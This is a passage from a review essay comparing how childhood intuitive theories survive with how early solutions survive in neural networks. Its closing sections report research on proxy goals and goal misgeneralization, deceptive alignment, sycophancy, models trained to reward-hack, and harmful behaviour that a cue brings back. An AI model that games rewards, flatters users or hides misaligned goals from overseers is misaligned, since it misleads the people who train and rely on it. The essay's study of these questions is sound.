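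The results were broadly as expected. In the final block without a curriculum, 41.7% of people with one-feature practice used both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 51.4% of those with two-feature practice. With the simple-to-complex order, 78.8% of the one-feature group and 73.4% of the two-feature group did so. The type of practice had no reliable overall effect on test accuracy, so its influence depended on the later training.

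People probably carried over a habit of attending to one feature. They could not have carried over a belief about particular insects, because the insects in the main task were new. To test whether the effect in the networks depended on compression, the researchers prevented the hidden layer from changing. The simple-to-complex order still helped, but by the same amount after either kind of practice. They could not do this with people, so they inferred attention from how much people slowed down when a feature changed between trials.

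An early simple rule can influence learning by making some evidence harder to notice, even if the rule doesn't remain as a rival theory. Like entrenchment, this is a better explanation of why people struggle to learn something new than of why the old answer would remain afterwards.

Rubruck and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues, who found that adults, but not children, benefit from seeing exceptions late. They suggest that adults' representations are more compressed than children's, so adults have more to overcome. If this is right, experiments with adults may be a poor guide to how children form their first theories.

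### What adoptees keep of a lost language

Adults regularly see stones fall faster than leaves, which keeps reinforcing their early intuitions about falling objects. International adoption comes closer to showing what happens to early learning after reinforcement stops, because an adopted child may abruptly stop hearing their first language. These children usually catch up with their new classmates within a few years, and as adults they have no conscious memory of the first language.

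Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, scanned children while they did a memory task with French speech sounds. One group had only ever spoken French, another had been adopted from China before the age of three and now spoke only French, and a third spoke both Chinese and French. All three groups did equally well, but both groups with early exposure to Chinese also used brain regions involved in cognitive control. Early experience had evidently affected how the adopted children processed French. The scans don't show that they still had any usable knowledge of Chinese.

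Relearning gives better evidence that early learning survives. Korean adoptees raised in Sweden or the Netherlands were quicker as adults to learn to distinguish Korean speech sounds than people never exposed to the language. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* followed up the Dutch result by testing whether the benefit extends to pronouncing the sounds. Its participants had no conscious knowledge of Korean, and about half of the adoptees had left Korea early in their first year.

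This is an example of savings, an effect that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. In the Swedish study, however, the adoptees' advantage applied only to sounds, and they did worse than non-adopted Swedish speakers at judging whether Korean sentences were grammatical.

Many researchers attribute these traces to a critical period early in life when the brain is especially easy to shape. Adoptees learn their first language at a younger age than their second, so age and order of learning always go together in them.

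### Speech models that changed language

Speech recognition models don't mature, so researchers can use them to test whether the order of training alone leaves traces. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained such models on recordings in one language and then switched them abruptly to another, using English, French and German. Engineers often reduce the size of the training steps towards the end, which could protect early learning by slowing later changes. The team left this out so that it couldn't explain any traces.

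Researchers trained one set of models on German and then on French. The models soon predicted the next fragment of a French word about as accurately as models never trained on German (93.6% against 93.7%). To measure how much German remained, the researchers connected the part of the model that processes sound to the output part of a model trained on German. Accuracy fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training steps of the switch to French, about the same as when the output part received scrambled input (25.4%).

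This may exaggerate the loss, because the sound-processing part could have kept information in a form that the old output part couldn't use. The researchers found that it did keep some when they trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from the activity in each layer. In the first four of the 12 sound-processing layers, which deal with basic features of sound, the classifier did better with models that had started with German than with models that had only learned French.

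Plantinga and colleagues also compared how models organised the same German recordings. Models that had switched from German to French remained slightly more like German models than French-only models were. This similarity faded until about 15,000 steps of French training, then levelled off. In three of the four language switches tested, the trace of the first language was largest after a moderate amount of training in that language and slowly declined with more.

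Finally, the researchers trained the models on German again. Those with early German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French and had never been trained on German. If a French-only model needed 1,000 steps, a model with early German would need 857 and one with early English about 983. Almost all of the savings therefore came from early training on German rather than on just any earlier language.

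To find which layers made relearning faster, the team swapped layers between models with early exposure to German and models trained only on French. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the first four layers. This is stronger evidence than finding a trace of German in those layers, because it shows that the layers contribute to faster relearning.

Plantinga and colleagues think the lowest layers last because higher layers come to depend on them, so changing the lowest would disrupt the rest. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. Many features of sound are useful in both German and French, so French training would maintain them. Other features may have remained because they didn't harm the model's French. In any case, the traces show that early experience can have lasting effects without a critical period, although brain maturation may still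 add to those effects in people.

### Savings without a rival answer

Models that relearn German faster have kept something from early training. After the switch to French, though, their outputs stood for fragments of French words, so no German transcription could compete with the French one, even on difficult recordings. The experiment could therefore detect faster relearning, known as savings, but not a return of the old behaviour under pressure.

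The languages also don't contradict each other, as a childhood theory and later science can. Someone can learn French without rejecting German, but to learn that air has weight, they have to reject the idea that it weighs nothing. In the coexistence view, the childhood idea still influences adults' answers. Savings only show that earlier learning affects how quickly a person or network can relearn something. The equivalent for naive physics would be that physicists could relearn the impetus theory faster than people who had never held it could learn it, even if the theory no longer affected any of the physicists' judgments.

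If a retained birth language interfered with the language learned after adoption, adoptees with stronger brain responses to the sounds of their birth language should have weaker responses to the sounds of the later one. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* tested this in Chinese-born adults who had grown up in Sweden, measuring the brain's automatic response to changes in Chinese tones and Swedish vowels. Participants with stronger responses to the tones also tended to have stronger responses to the vowels, which gives no sign that the two languages compete. However, some people may have larger brain responses to any sound, which could hide a small amount of interference.

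## What happens to early solutions inside neural networks

After Plantinga and colleagues switched their speech models to French, the models could no longer give German answers but could relearn German quickly. In other networks, later learning sometimes builds on early solutions, and training sometimes removes them. An early solution can also compete with a newer one for a while, or remain intact underneath it. Two equally accurate networks can be in different states, so researchers can't rely on their answers alone. They remove parts of a network to see which answers change, exchange parts with copies saved earlier in training, or train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from the network's internal activity.

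### Successes that a network keeps

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared image-recognition networks with a linear classifier. A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total is high or low. To find out how much of a network's success such a classifier could explain, the team calculated

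$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

where $F$ is the network's answer, $L$ is the linear classifier's answer and $Y$ is the correct one. The first term is how much the network's answer reveals about the correct answer. The second is how much it would still reveal to someone who already knew the linear classifier's answer.

Early in training, the linear classifier explained almost everything the networks got right. On one task with photographs, it accounted for 80% of the network's success at the end of this stage, compared with 31% for a classifier that was just as informative about the correct answer but otherwise random. The networks then learned more complicated patterns, and $\mu$ levelled off without falling. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that networks retain the simple classifier they learn first.

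The levelling off is partly built into the measure, though. The same quantity can be written as

$$\mu = I(L;Y) - I(L;Y \mid F).$$

If a network is always right, the linear classifier's answer adds no information about the correct label, so the second term is zero and $\mu$ equals $I(L;Y)$ however the network works. Similarly, a physicist predicts that a stone will land before a leaf, as the childhood theory does, whether or not the physicist still holds that theory. For networks that make mistakes, the result does show that they gained new correct answers without losing the old ones. But the measure uses only the networks' answers, so it can't show that the early solution is still inside them.

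### Later parts that depend on early ones

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked inside BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It has 144 attention heads, components that let it draw on other words in a text as it processes each word.

The researchers gave BERT further training, known as fine-tuning, in judging whether one sentence implies another. A useful shortcut is to say yes if the sentences share many words. This fails on tricky pairs such as "the doctor advised the president" and "the president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs soon levelled off, while its accuracy on tricky pairs started to rise much later.

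Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT to test whether it contained one group of heads for the shortcut and a separate group for grammar that eventually took over. They replaced the activity of some heads with its average and searched for smaller sets of heads that still reproduced the full network's answers. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks got about 75% of ordinary pairs right but failed on almost all the tricky ones.

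Separate groups should have had few heads in common, but nine heads turned up in every subnetwork, including those that could handle some tricky pairs. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number in all of them would be

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008.$$

This is a low bar, because every search was looking for important heads in the same network. It is more informative that the same nine heads turned up when the researchers pruned a copy saved just before BERT began to master the tricky pairs. Four of the nine mainly link words that occur in both sentences. The researchers then removed heads from the full network:

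| Heads removed | Correct on ordinary pairs | Correct when subject and object are swapped | Correct with a misleading preposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| The most important one | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
| Three of the nine | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

In every tricky pair, the first sentence did not imply the second, so a score of 3.6% means that BERT wrongly answered "implies" for over 96% of the swapped sentences. Removing heads that seemed to serve the shortcut made BERT's answers fit the shortcut even better. Bhaskar and colleagues' explanation is that later heads need information about which words are repeated to detect whether those words have changed roles.

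The early solution survives in a sense, but as useful information rather than a mistaken theory. It resembles the early tendency to see self-moving things as agents, which adults still need in order to recognise animals. The heavily pruned networks resemble the patients with Alzheimer's disease, because they lost the more difficult skill and kept the simple one. But the pruning procedure kept whatever worked best on ordinary pairs, so it would have kept a simple shortcut however late BERT had learned it.

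The nine heads may also have been detecting repeated words before fine-tuning, since several of them appeared again when the researchers trained BERT to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that models with seven billion or more adjustable numbers may learn differently.

A network can also keep an early feature while changing how it calculates that feature. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) followed 10,000 features in an image-recognition network. It classed a feature as simple if a probe could read it from the first layers, and as complex if it became readable only near the last layers. The colours of grass and sky were simple, and ears and other parts of objects were complex. Simple features dominated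 early in training. Later, the features that most influenced the network's decisions became readable at earlier and earlier layers, which the researchers compare to sediment settling.

Fel and colleagues cut the size of the training steps tenfold at three points during training, which may have protected what the network had already learned. But smaller steps alone wouldn't explain why important features moved to earlier layers.

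### Memorised sums and weight decay

Training can also remove an early solution. The best-understood case is a small transformer that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but almost all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it abruptly began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

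The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as rotations around a circle, combines the rotations for $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, each cosine is 1, so the total is 5. For an answer that is off by one, it is about −2. (In the real network, the five terms don't count exactly equally.) The method works for any pair of numbers, whereas memorised answers work only for the sums in the training set.

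Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could test for it in copies of the network saved during training. In one test, they removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured its loss on the training sums. This should make little difference if the network was relying on memorized answers. In the other test, they kept only those frequencies, which should improve performance only if the network had already learned the general method.

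For the first 1,400 steps, the network only memorised answers. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the general method and relied less on memory, although its scores on both sets of sums hardly changed. The sudden improvement came between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network got rid of the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that drowned out the general method.

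The reason for the removal is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its simplest form, it changes the training rule to

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - \eta\lambda w$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. A weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. Nanda and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, so each step multiplied a weight by 0.999 before any other change. A weight that nothing else maintained would halve in about 690 steps and lose 99% of its size during the 4,600 steps of the clean-up. The general method fits the training sums with smaller weights than memorising does, so once it was complete, the network no longer needed the memorised answers to keep its loss low.

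Little that was useful seems to have remained of the old answers. When the researchers blocked the ten directions of internal activity that carry the general method, the network's loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ it would get by giving every answer an equal chance. This is as close to replacement as any result discussed here, but the two solutions first existed side by side for thousands of steps. The researchers did not test for savings, so the network might still have been able to relearn the old answers unusually quickly.

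Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, the network never grokked. The memorised answers did not fade with time alone. Unlike a childhood theory, they were correct for every sum they covered.

Later research has kept the main explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still describes grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples, because memorising so few sums is more efficient. An early kind of solution can therefore return even if it did not survive, because the network can learn it again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding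 in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the original change as a move from rote memorisation to a principled understanding of addition. That seems fair for this task, although few tasks have a general method this neat.

### Two strategies in competition

Weight decay does not always favour the later solution. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label a handwritten character after seeing other characters with their labels. The networks could copy the label of a matching character in the input, which is a form of in-context learning, or remember the label from training, since each character always had the same one. They first learned to copy. With more training, they gradually lost this ability and relied on memory, even though copying still gave the right answer and their loss kept falling.

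Adding a penalty on large weights, which works much like weight decay, stopped copying from fading throughout training. Copying apparently needs smaller weights than memory does. This is the opposite of what happened in the addition task, where weight decay helped remove the earlier solution. Very strong penalties made copying fade again, probably because they restricted the network too much.

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the change in a network with only two layers. Its later strategy was a mixture. The network had memorized the right label but could output it only if that label also appeared in the input.

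To see which strategy was stronger, the researchers swapped the labels in the input. For example, two characters that had always had the labels 24 and 25 now appeared with 25 and 24. Copying and memory then gave opposite answers, much as the intuitive theory and the science do on a counterintuitive statement. The network first followed the input almost every time, then about half the time, and finally almost never. The two strategies coexisted, in a fairly literal sense, from about 3 million to 20 million training examples, but not afterward.

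The researchers then swapped layers between copies of the network saved at different points in training. When they gave the earlier copies the second layer from the end of training, the copies behaved almost as before, except for those saved at the very start. When they froze the first layer, the network's strategy stopped changing. The switch from copying to memory had therefore happened in the first layer, while the new strategy reused the second. Whether the early solution survived depends on whether we mean its behaviour, which disappeared, or its machinery, half of which remained.

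The later strategy had also helped networks learn the earlier one, copying. Networks trained on examples that only copying could solve learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already switched to the later strategy. However, a network that had fully learned the later strategy first never began to copy when the researchers moved it to examples that either strategy could solve.

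Singh and colleagues summarised the competition in a simple model. Leaving out some detail, its loss is

$$(E_1 + m)\,E_2 + \alpha C$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors of the early and later strategies, and $C$ is a cost, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping both. If $m$ is zero, reducing either error to zero makes the first term vanish, so the strategy that the network learns faster can win for good. If $m$ is positive, only the later strategy can make the first term vanish, and the early one eventually fades.

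This suggested that copying would last if it became as good as memory in the long run. The researchers made copying easier by putting the exact image the network had to label into the input, instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then persisted, and showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer network. Being learned early seems to have helped a solution last when it was about as good as its rival, but it wasn't enough to preserve a worse one. The same is true of old rules in Ohlsson's equations. These networks are far smaller than commercial language models, which can clearly both copy and remember.

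### Old skills under a new one

When engineers fine-tune a network, they usually take much smaller steps than in the original training. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked how much of an earlier skill survives this. They trained a transformer on several tasks. One was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, and the letter was usually *a* and much less often *b*. They then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer without learning anything new about *b*:

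$$\text{number of } b = \text{number of } a + 1$$

The fine-tuned network did well on such strings and badly on others, and it no longer seemed able to count *a*. But removing just 5 to 15 neurons, the small units in its layers, restored much of that ability and damaged the new skill. The ability to count must still have been there, since deleting so few neurons could hardly have created it. Probes could also recover the number of *a*'s from the network's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the part that fine-tuning added a wrapper, because it changes the old skill's output without changing much of the skill itself.

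Retraining suggested the same thing. The network recovered perfect accuracy on *a* in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had originally learned to count *b*. This is another example of savings. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps when the network had practised *b* more in its original training.

They repeated the experiment with small models that write children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, then received fine-tuning meant to stop them. Some still wrote many twists afterwards, so their quick recovery when retrained is weaker evidence that the earlier learning survived. Two others wrote twists in only 12% of their stories, the same rate as a comparison model that had not seen twists in its original training. After 30 steps of retraining, these two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the comparison model in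 31%. After 3,000 steps, all three were at 75% to 81%.

Of all these results, the wrapper comes closest to the coexistence view, since an old ability remains and something newer overrides it. But the network kept its count of *a* through fine-tuning partly because the new answer depended on that count. Nothing suggests that adults similarly reach Newtonian answers by applying the impetus theory and correcting the result. Larger fine-tuning steps also changed the network more, so the usual small steps may have helped the old ability survive.

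### Early or merely simple

Networks have a simplicity bias, so the solutions that survive from early training are usually simple. They may survive because they are simple rather than because they were learned early. Some biases exist before training begins. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that probes could read an object's colour perfectly from parts of untrained networks. Shape was harder to read, and texture was harder still.

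When colour and shape predicted the correct label equally well, the trained networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. The networks' structure already favoured colour, even though they had never learned it first in any useful sense. This is closer to the idea that childhood theories survive because they have innate foundations than to the idea that they survive because they were learned early.

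*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment that nobody can do with children, in which researchers trained some networks on a difficult feature before an easy one. When networks learned both features together, the easy one accounted for far more of their internal activity. Learning the difficult one first narrowed this gap but did not remove it.

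The researchers also counted activity that represented the separate input patterns making up the difficult feature. On this measure, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the difficult feature first, and a few had slightly more activity representing the difficult feature. The gap remained large in networks that had learned both features together. The order of learning therefore matters even when researchers control for which feature is easier. However, the amount of internal activity a feature takes up is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the network's answers.

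### Cutting a reasoning model's thinking short

None of these networks was tested under time pressure. The closest equivalent is to limit the reasoning of a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An experimenter can cut these steps short or leave them out, then count how many of the extra mistakes match the answer a tempting shortcut would give. For example, the model might correctly answer that the ball in De Neys's puzzle costs 5 cents when it can write out all its steps, but answer 10 cents when it can't.

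Such a result would show that the model needs the written steps to avoid the shortcut, but it wouldn't show when the model learned the shortcut. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing each word. Writing out steps lets it use one result to calculate the next. Without them, it has to answer with something it can calculate quickly. Fel and colleagues' results suggest that what a network can calculate quickly changes during training, because important features become available at earlier layers. A quick answer could therefore come from something the model learned late.

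The tempting answer may also have appeared throughout training because people often write it. Or the model may have learned it near the end, if its developers rewarded short and confident replies. The limit on steps can also cause mistakes, because a model that has learned to answer only after many steps is in an unfamiliar situation when it has none. In such situations, a network may fall back on a common answer, no matter when it learned it.

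Some of these explanations are easy to test. If the mistakes on four-option questions are just guesses, about a third of them should fall on each wrong option. Problems that need equally long calculations but have no tempting answer would show how many mistakes the limit causes by itself. Even if the mistakes mostly matched the shortcut's answer, researchers would still have to find out when the model learned the shortcut.

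For that, researchers could use copies of the model saved during training, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with BERT. If the hurried mistakes came from an early solution, the early copies should already make them, using the same parts that cause them in the finished model. Removing those parts from the finished model should reduce the hurried mistakes. It might also damage the correct answers, as it did in BERT, if the model had come to depend on the same parts for both. To find out whether the shortcut lasted because it was learned early, researchers would also need to train a second model on the same examples in a different order.

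## Whether early proxies in AI would persist in the same way

BERT's habit of looking for shared words was a proxy in the form of a feature. A proxy can also be a goal, which worries AI safety researchers more, because a capable system will pursue the wrong goal competently. Applied to goals, the analogy with childhood theories becomes an argument with four steps:

1. Early in training, an AI system learns to pursue a proxy, because the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal.
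2. Later training teaches it the intended goal.
3. The proxy survives, although the system normally no longer acts on it.
4. Some conditions, such as an unfamiliar situation, make the system act on it again.

If the coexistence view is right, an adult who knows biology but says, when rushed, that the sun is alive has gone through the equivalent of all four steps. Experiments on AI systems have mostly tested the steps separately, and the best-known example of a proxy goal covers only the first.

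### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin.

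When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills and was using them for the wrong goal. It picked up many coins that were on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained like this got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

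This agent is more like a child who has never had a science lesson than an adult who has, because nothing in its training favored the coin over the right-hand wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent had not learned the intended goal alongside the proxy.

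Langosco and colleagues also found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if it was placed elsewhere in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them throughout the level. A little contrary evidence may therefore be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy. But each mixture of levels was used to train a separate agent, so these results don't show what happens when later training contradicts a proxy the agent has already learned.

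### Which comes first

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger assumes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a system picks up many proxies early in training. A rough proxy for the goal is easy to find, and refining it brings diminishing gains. Langosco and colleagues add that a proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal, or be achieved more often.

Early proxies could plausibly persist in a game-playing agent that starts from random weights, but large language models learn in a different order. They first learn to predict text (pretraining), and then developers train them to behave as assistants (post-training). A model may therefore have read a great deal about honesty before any training rewards it for pleasing people. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is 1 Likely by Default* that if a model understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, it is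 very unlikely to become deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training only to serve some other goal. In the analogy, such a model would learn the science before the intuitive theory.

Some proxies seem to form late. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced how readily models give in to a user's stated opinion. The researchers scored how closely the questions a model gave in on matched those the finished model gave in on. Across 29 models, the median score before post-training was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match, and the highest was 0.31. Models' overall tendency to give in changed much less, rising in some and falling in others. A general tendency to agree may therefore come from pretraining, while post-training determines on which questions the finished model shows it.

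### Training that never corrects the proxy

Later training often fails to teach the intended goal because the proxy keeps working. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network for reading chest X-rays in which one attention head responded to text in the corners of the images. The head had relied on the corners in 123 images. After the researchers fine-tuned the network, it still did so in 122 of them with one method and 121 with another. The text was correlated with how common the disease was at each institution, so reading it still helped, and fine-tuning created no pressure to remove the habit.

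Withdrawing support for a proxy may also be much less effective than training against it. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on 605 examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 without this training. Deleting 151 of the examples made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers lowered the score by 21 points, even though the other 454 examples of hacking remained. The researchers changed the examples before training, so they didn't test later correction either, but their results suggest that a proxy won't disappear just because developers reward it less often.

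### Agents that learned two goals in turn

The closest experiment to the analogy is in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a blue diamond, and then trained copies of those agents to find a different one, such as a red cross. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first.

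After its training moved from blue diamonds to red crosses, the agent still strongly preferred blue things and diamond-shaped things. On average, the 96 agents trained in two stages preferred features of their first goal much more than did agents that had never needed those features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a target. As a simplified example, suppose the target is 10 and every feature starts at 0. Training on blue diamonds raises blue and diamond to 5 each. Training on red crosses then raises red and cross to 5 each, without lowering blue or diamond.

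If the goals share a feature, the first one also affects what the agent learns next. Training on red diamonds gives 5 to red and 5 to diamonds, so a red cross already has a value of 5 when the second stage begins. Red and crosses split the remaining 5 equally, which leaves crosses at 2.5 instead of the 5 they would have reached without the earlier training. The real agents showed this effect too, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's preferences considerably.

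The old values survived partly because training never opposed them. In this analysis, the maze contained only the current goal, so an agent in its second stage never went to a blue diamond and found it worthless. Brown and Young did train other agents with a worthless object in the maze, and their equations suggest what might happen if that object were the old goal. The agent chooses the new goal with probability

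$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{e^{v_n}}{e^{v_n} + e^{v_o} + 1}$$

where $v_n$ and $v_o$ are the values of the new and old objects, and the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training lowers $v_o$, but the push gets weaker as the agent chooses the old object less often. Suppose training ends with $v_n = 6$ and $v_o = 1$ (made-up values). The agent then goes to the new object 99% of the time. In a maze with only the old object, it still goes there with probability

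$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 1} \approx 0.73.$$

An agent could therefore look almost perfectly corrected during training and still pursue the old goal when the new one is absent. This is only a prediction from a simplified model that assumes the values of features are additive.

The experiment gives modest support to the idea that coming first matters. A version of the model that ignored the first stage predicted the agents' choices clearly worse than the full model (an average error of 0.204, versus 0.151). A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model (0.153). Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random starting point, but the results were similar across so many pairs of goals that chance is unlikely to explain the main pattern.

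### Corrections that leave something behind

In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), other researchers did train image classifiers against what they had learned first. The classifiers had come to treat a small patch as a sign of a car, and adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of their answers. After training on counterexamples, the figure fell to about 10.1%, compared with 1.2% for classifiers that had never learned the shortcut. The correction thus removed a little over 70% of the shortcut's influence. The rest might be a surviving proxy, or the correction might have been too short. The experiment also tested a feature rather than a goal, so the result may not apply to goals.

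*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested something closer to goals. Its simulated learners went through a social phase that taught them a rule of conduct and a "sandbox" phase that favoured breaking it. When the sandbox came first, learners still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations of social training. But these learners had full replay, so they kept training on stored experiences from the earlier phase. When the social phase came first, a network without replay lost its good conduct completely in every run. Early learning seems to have lasted because the learners kept rehearsing it, which is closer to continued reinforcement than to an advantage from coming first.

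If early goals were generally hard to remove, developers could also make good ones last by teaching them early. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained language models to have a good character and then rewarded them for cheating on programming tasks. The character training did not prevent the models from learning to cheat, though it may still have influenced them in other situations.

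### Bad answers that return with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether a cue can bring back behaviour that later training seems to have removed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code without warning the user. This kind of training can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and it then gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions.

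When the researchers told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate of harmful answers rose to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the cue. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The increase resembles a childhood answer that returns in the right context, but 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, from eight questions asked 100 times in each of three training runs. When the researchers instead mixed the two kinds of training, with insecure code making up 20% of the examples, the cue led to harmful answers 22.3% of the time. Doing the helpful training afterwards evidently left much less harmful behavior for the cue to bring back.

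The harmful behaviour was also not an early proxy, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be helpful before the researchers taught it to write insecure code. The later helpful training therefore restored an older behaviour. This later training consisted of ordinary conversations, so it may have done little to correct the model in situations that look like programming.

### Where AI training differs from childhood

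Intuitive theories are beliefs, whereas the proxies in this argument are goals. A hammer and a feather landing together on the moon is evidence against the belief that heavier things fall faster, but no observation can show that "go right" is false, because a goal isn't a claim about the world. Goals might therefore last longer, since a system could learn exactly where the coin is and still not pursue it. However, training doesn't need to give the system evidence against a goal, because it changes the weights that produce the behaviour.

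The distinction between beliefs and goals is less clear in simple agents, where a tendency to go right works much like a belief that reward lies to the right. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies. The critic's prediction is roughly a belief and the actor's tendency is roughly a goal, so correcting one may not correct the other.

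Everyday experience also keeps seeming to confirm childhood theories. Adults still see leaves fall slowly, which fits the belief that lighter things fall more slowly, whereas AI developers can stop rewarding a proxy or start penalising it. If continued reinforcement is what preserves childhood theories, this is probably the most important difference between the two cases. But developers can penalise a proxy only if they have noticed it and can produce cases where it fails. Many proxies will be right most of the time, and ordinary training will keep reinforcing them. For example, answers that win approval are usually accurate.

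Effortful inhibition has no established counterpart in neural networks. The closest may be what happens when models are trained to forget dangerous or private information. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that this training can leave the knowledge intact and add neurons that hide it, so that a little retraining brings it back. Networks can also fail to ignore an irrelevant association. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a useless key influenced how an agent moved through a grid. The researchers conjecture that the agent associated keys with progress in games and did not consistently suppress that association.

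Two tendencies can coexist and compete without a separate process that suppresses one of them, so the lack of such a process in AI matters less than it might seem. The evidence for one in people is also mixed.

Finally, training can overwrite a network's weights, as it did with the memorised sums. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that overwriting can take far longer than changing the network's behaviour. They trained small language models on an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret text that used those rules. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the size of the training steps doubled the time needed to change the behaviour and quadrupled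 the time needed to lose the underlying representations.

Developers who stop training once a model behaves well may therefore leave much of the earlier learning in place. Weight decay made that learning disappear sooner. But a model that can still interpret an old rule may have no tendency to use it, just as a physicist can recognise the impetus theory in a student's answer without believing it.

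### Arguments from human learning and from training order

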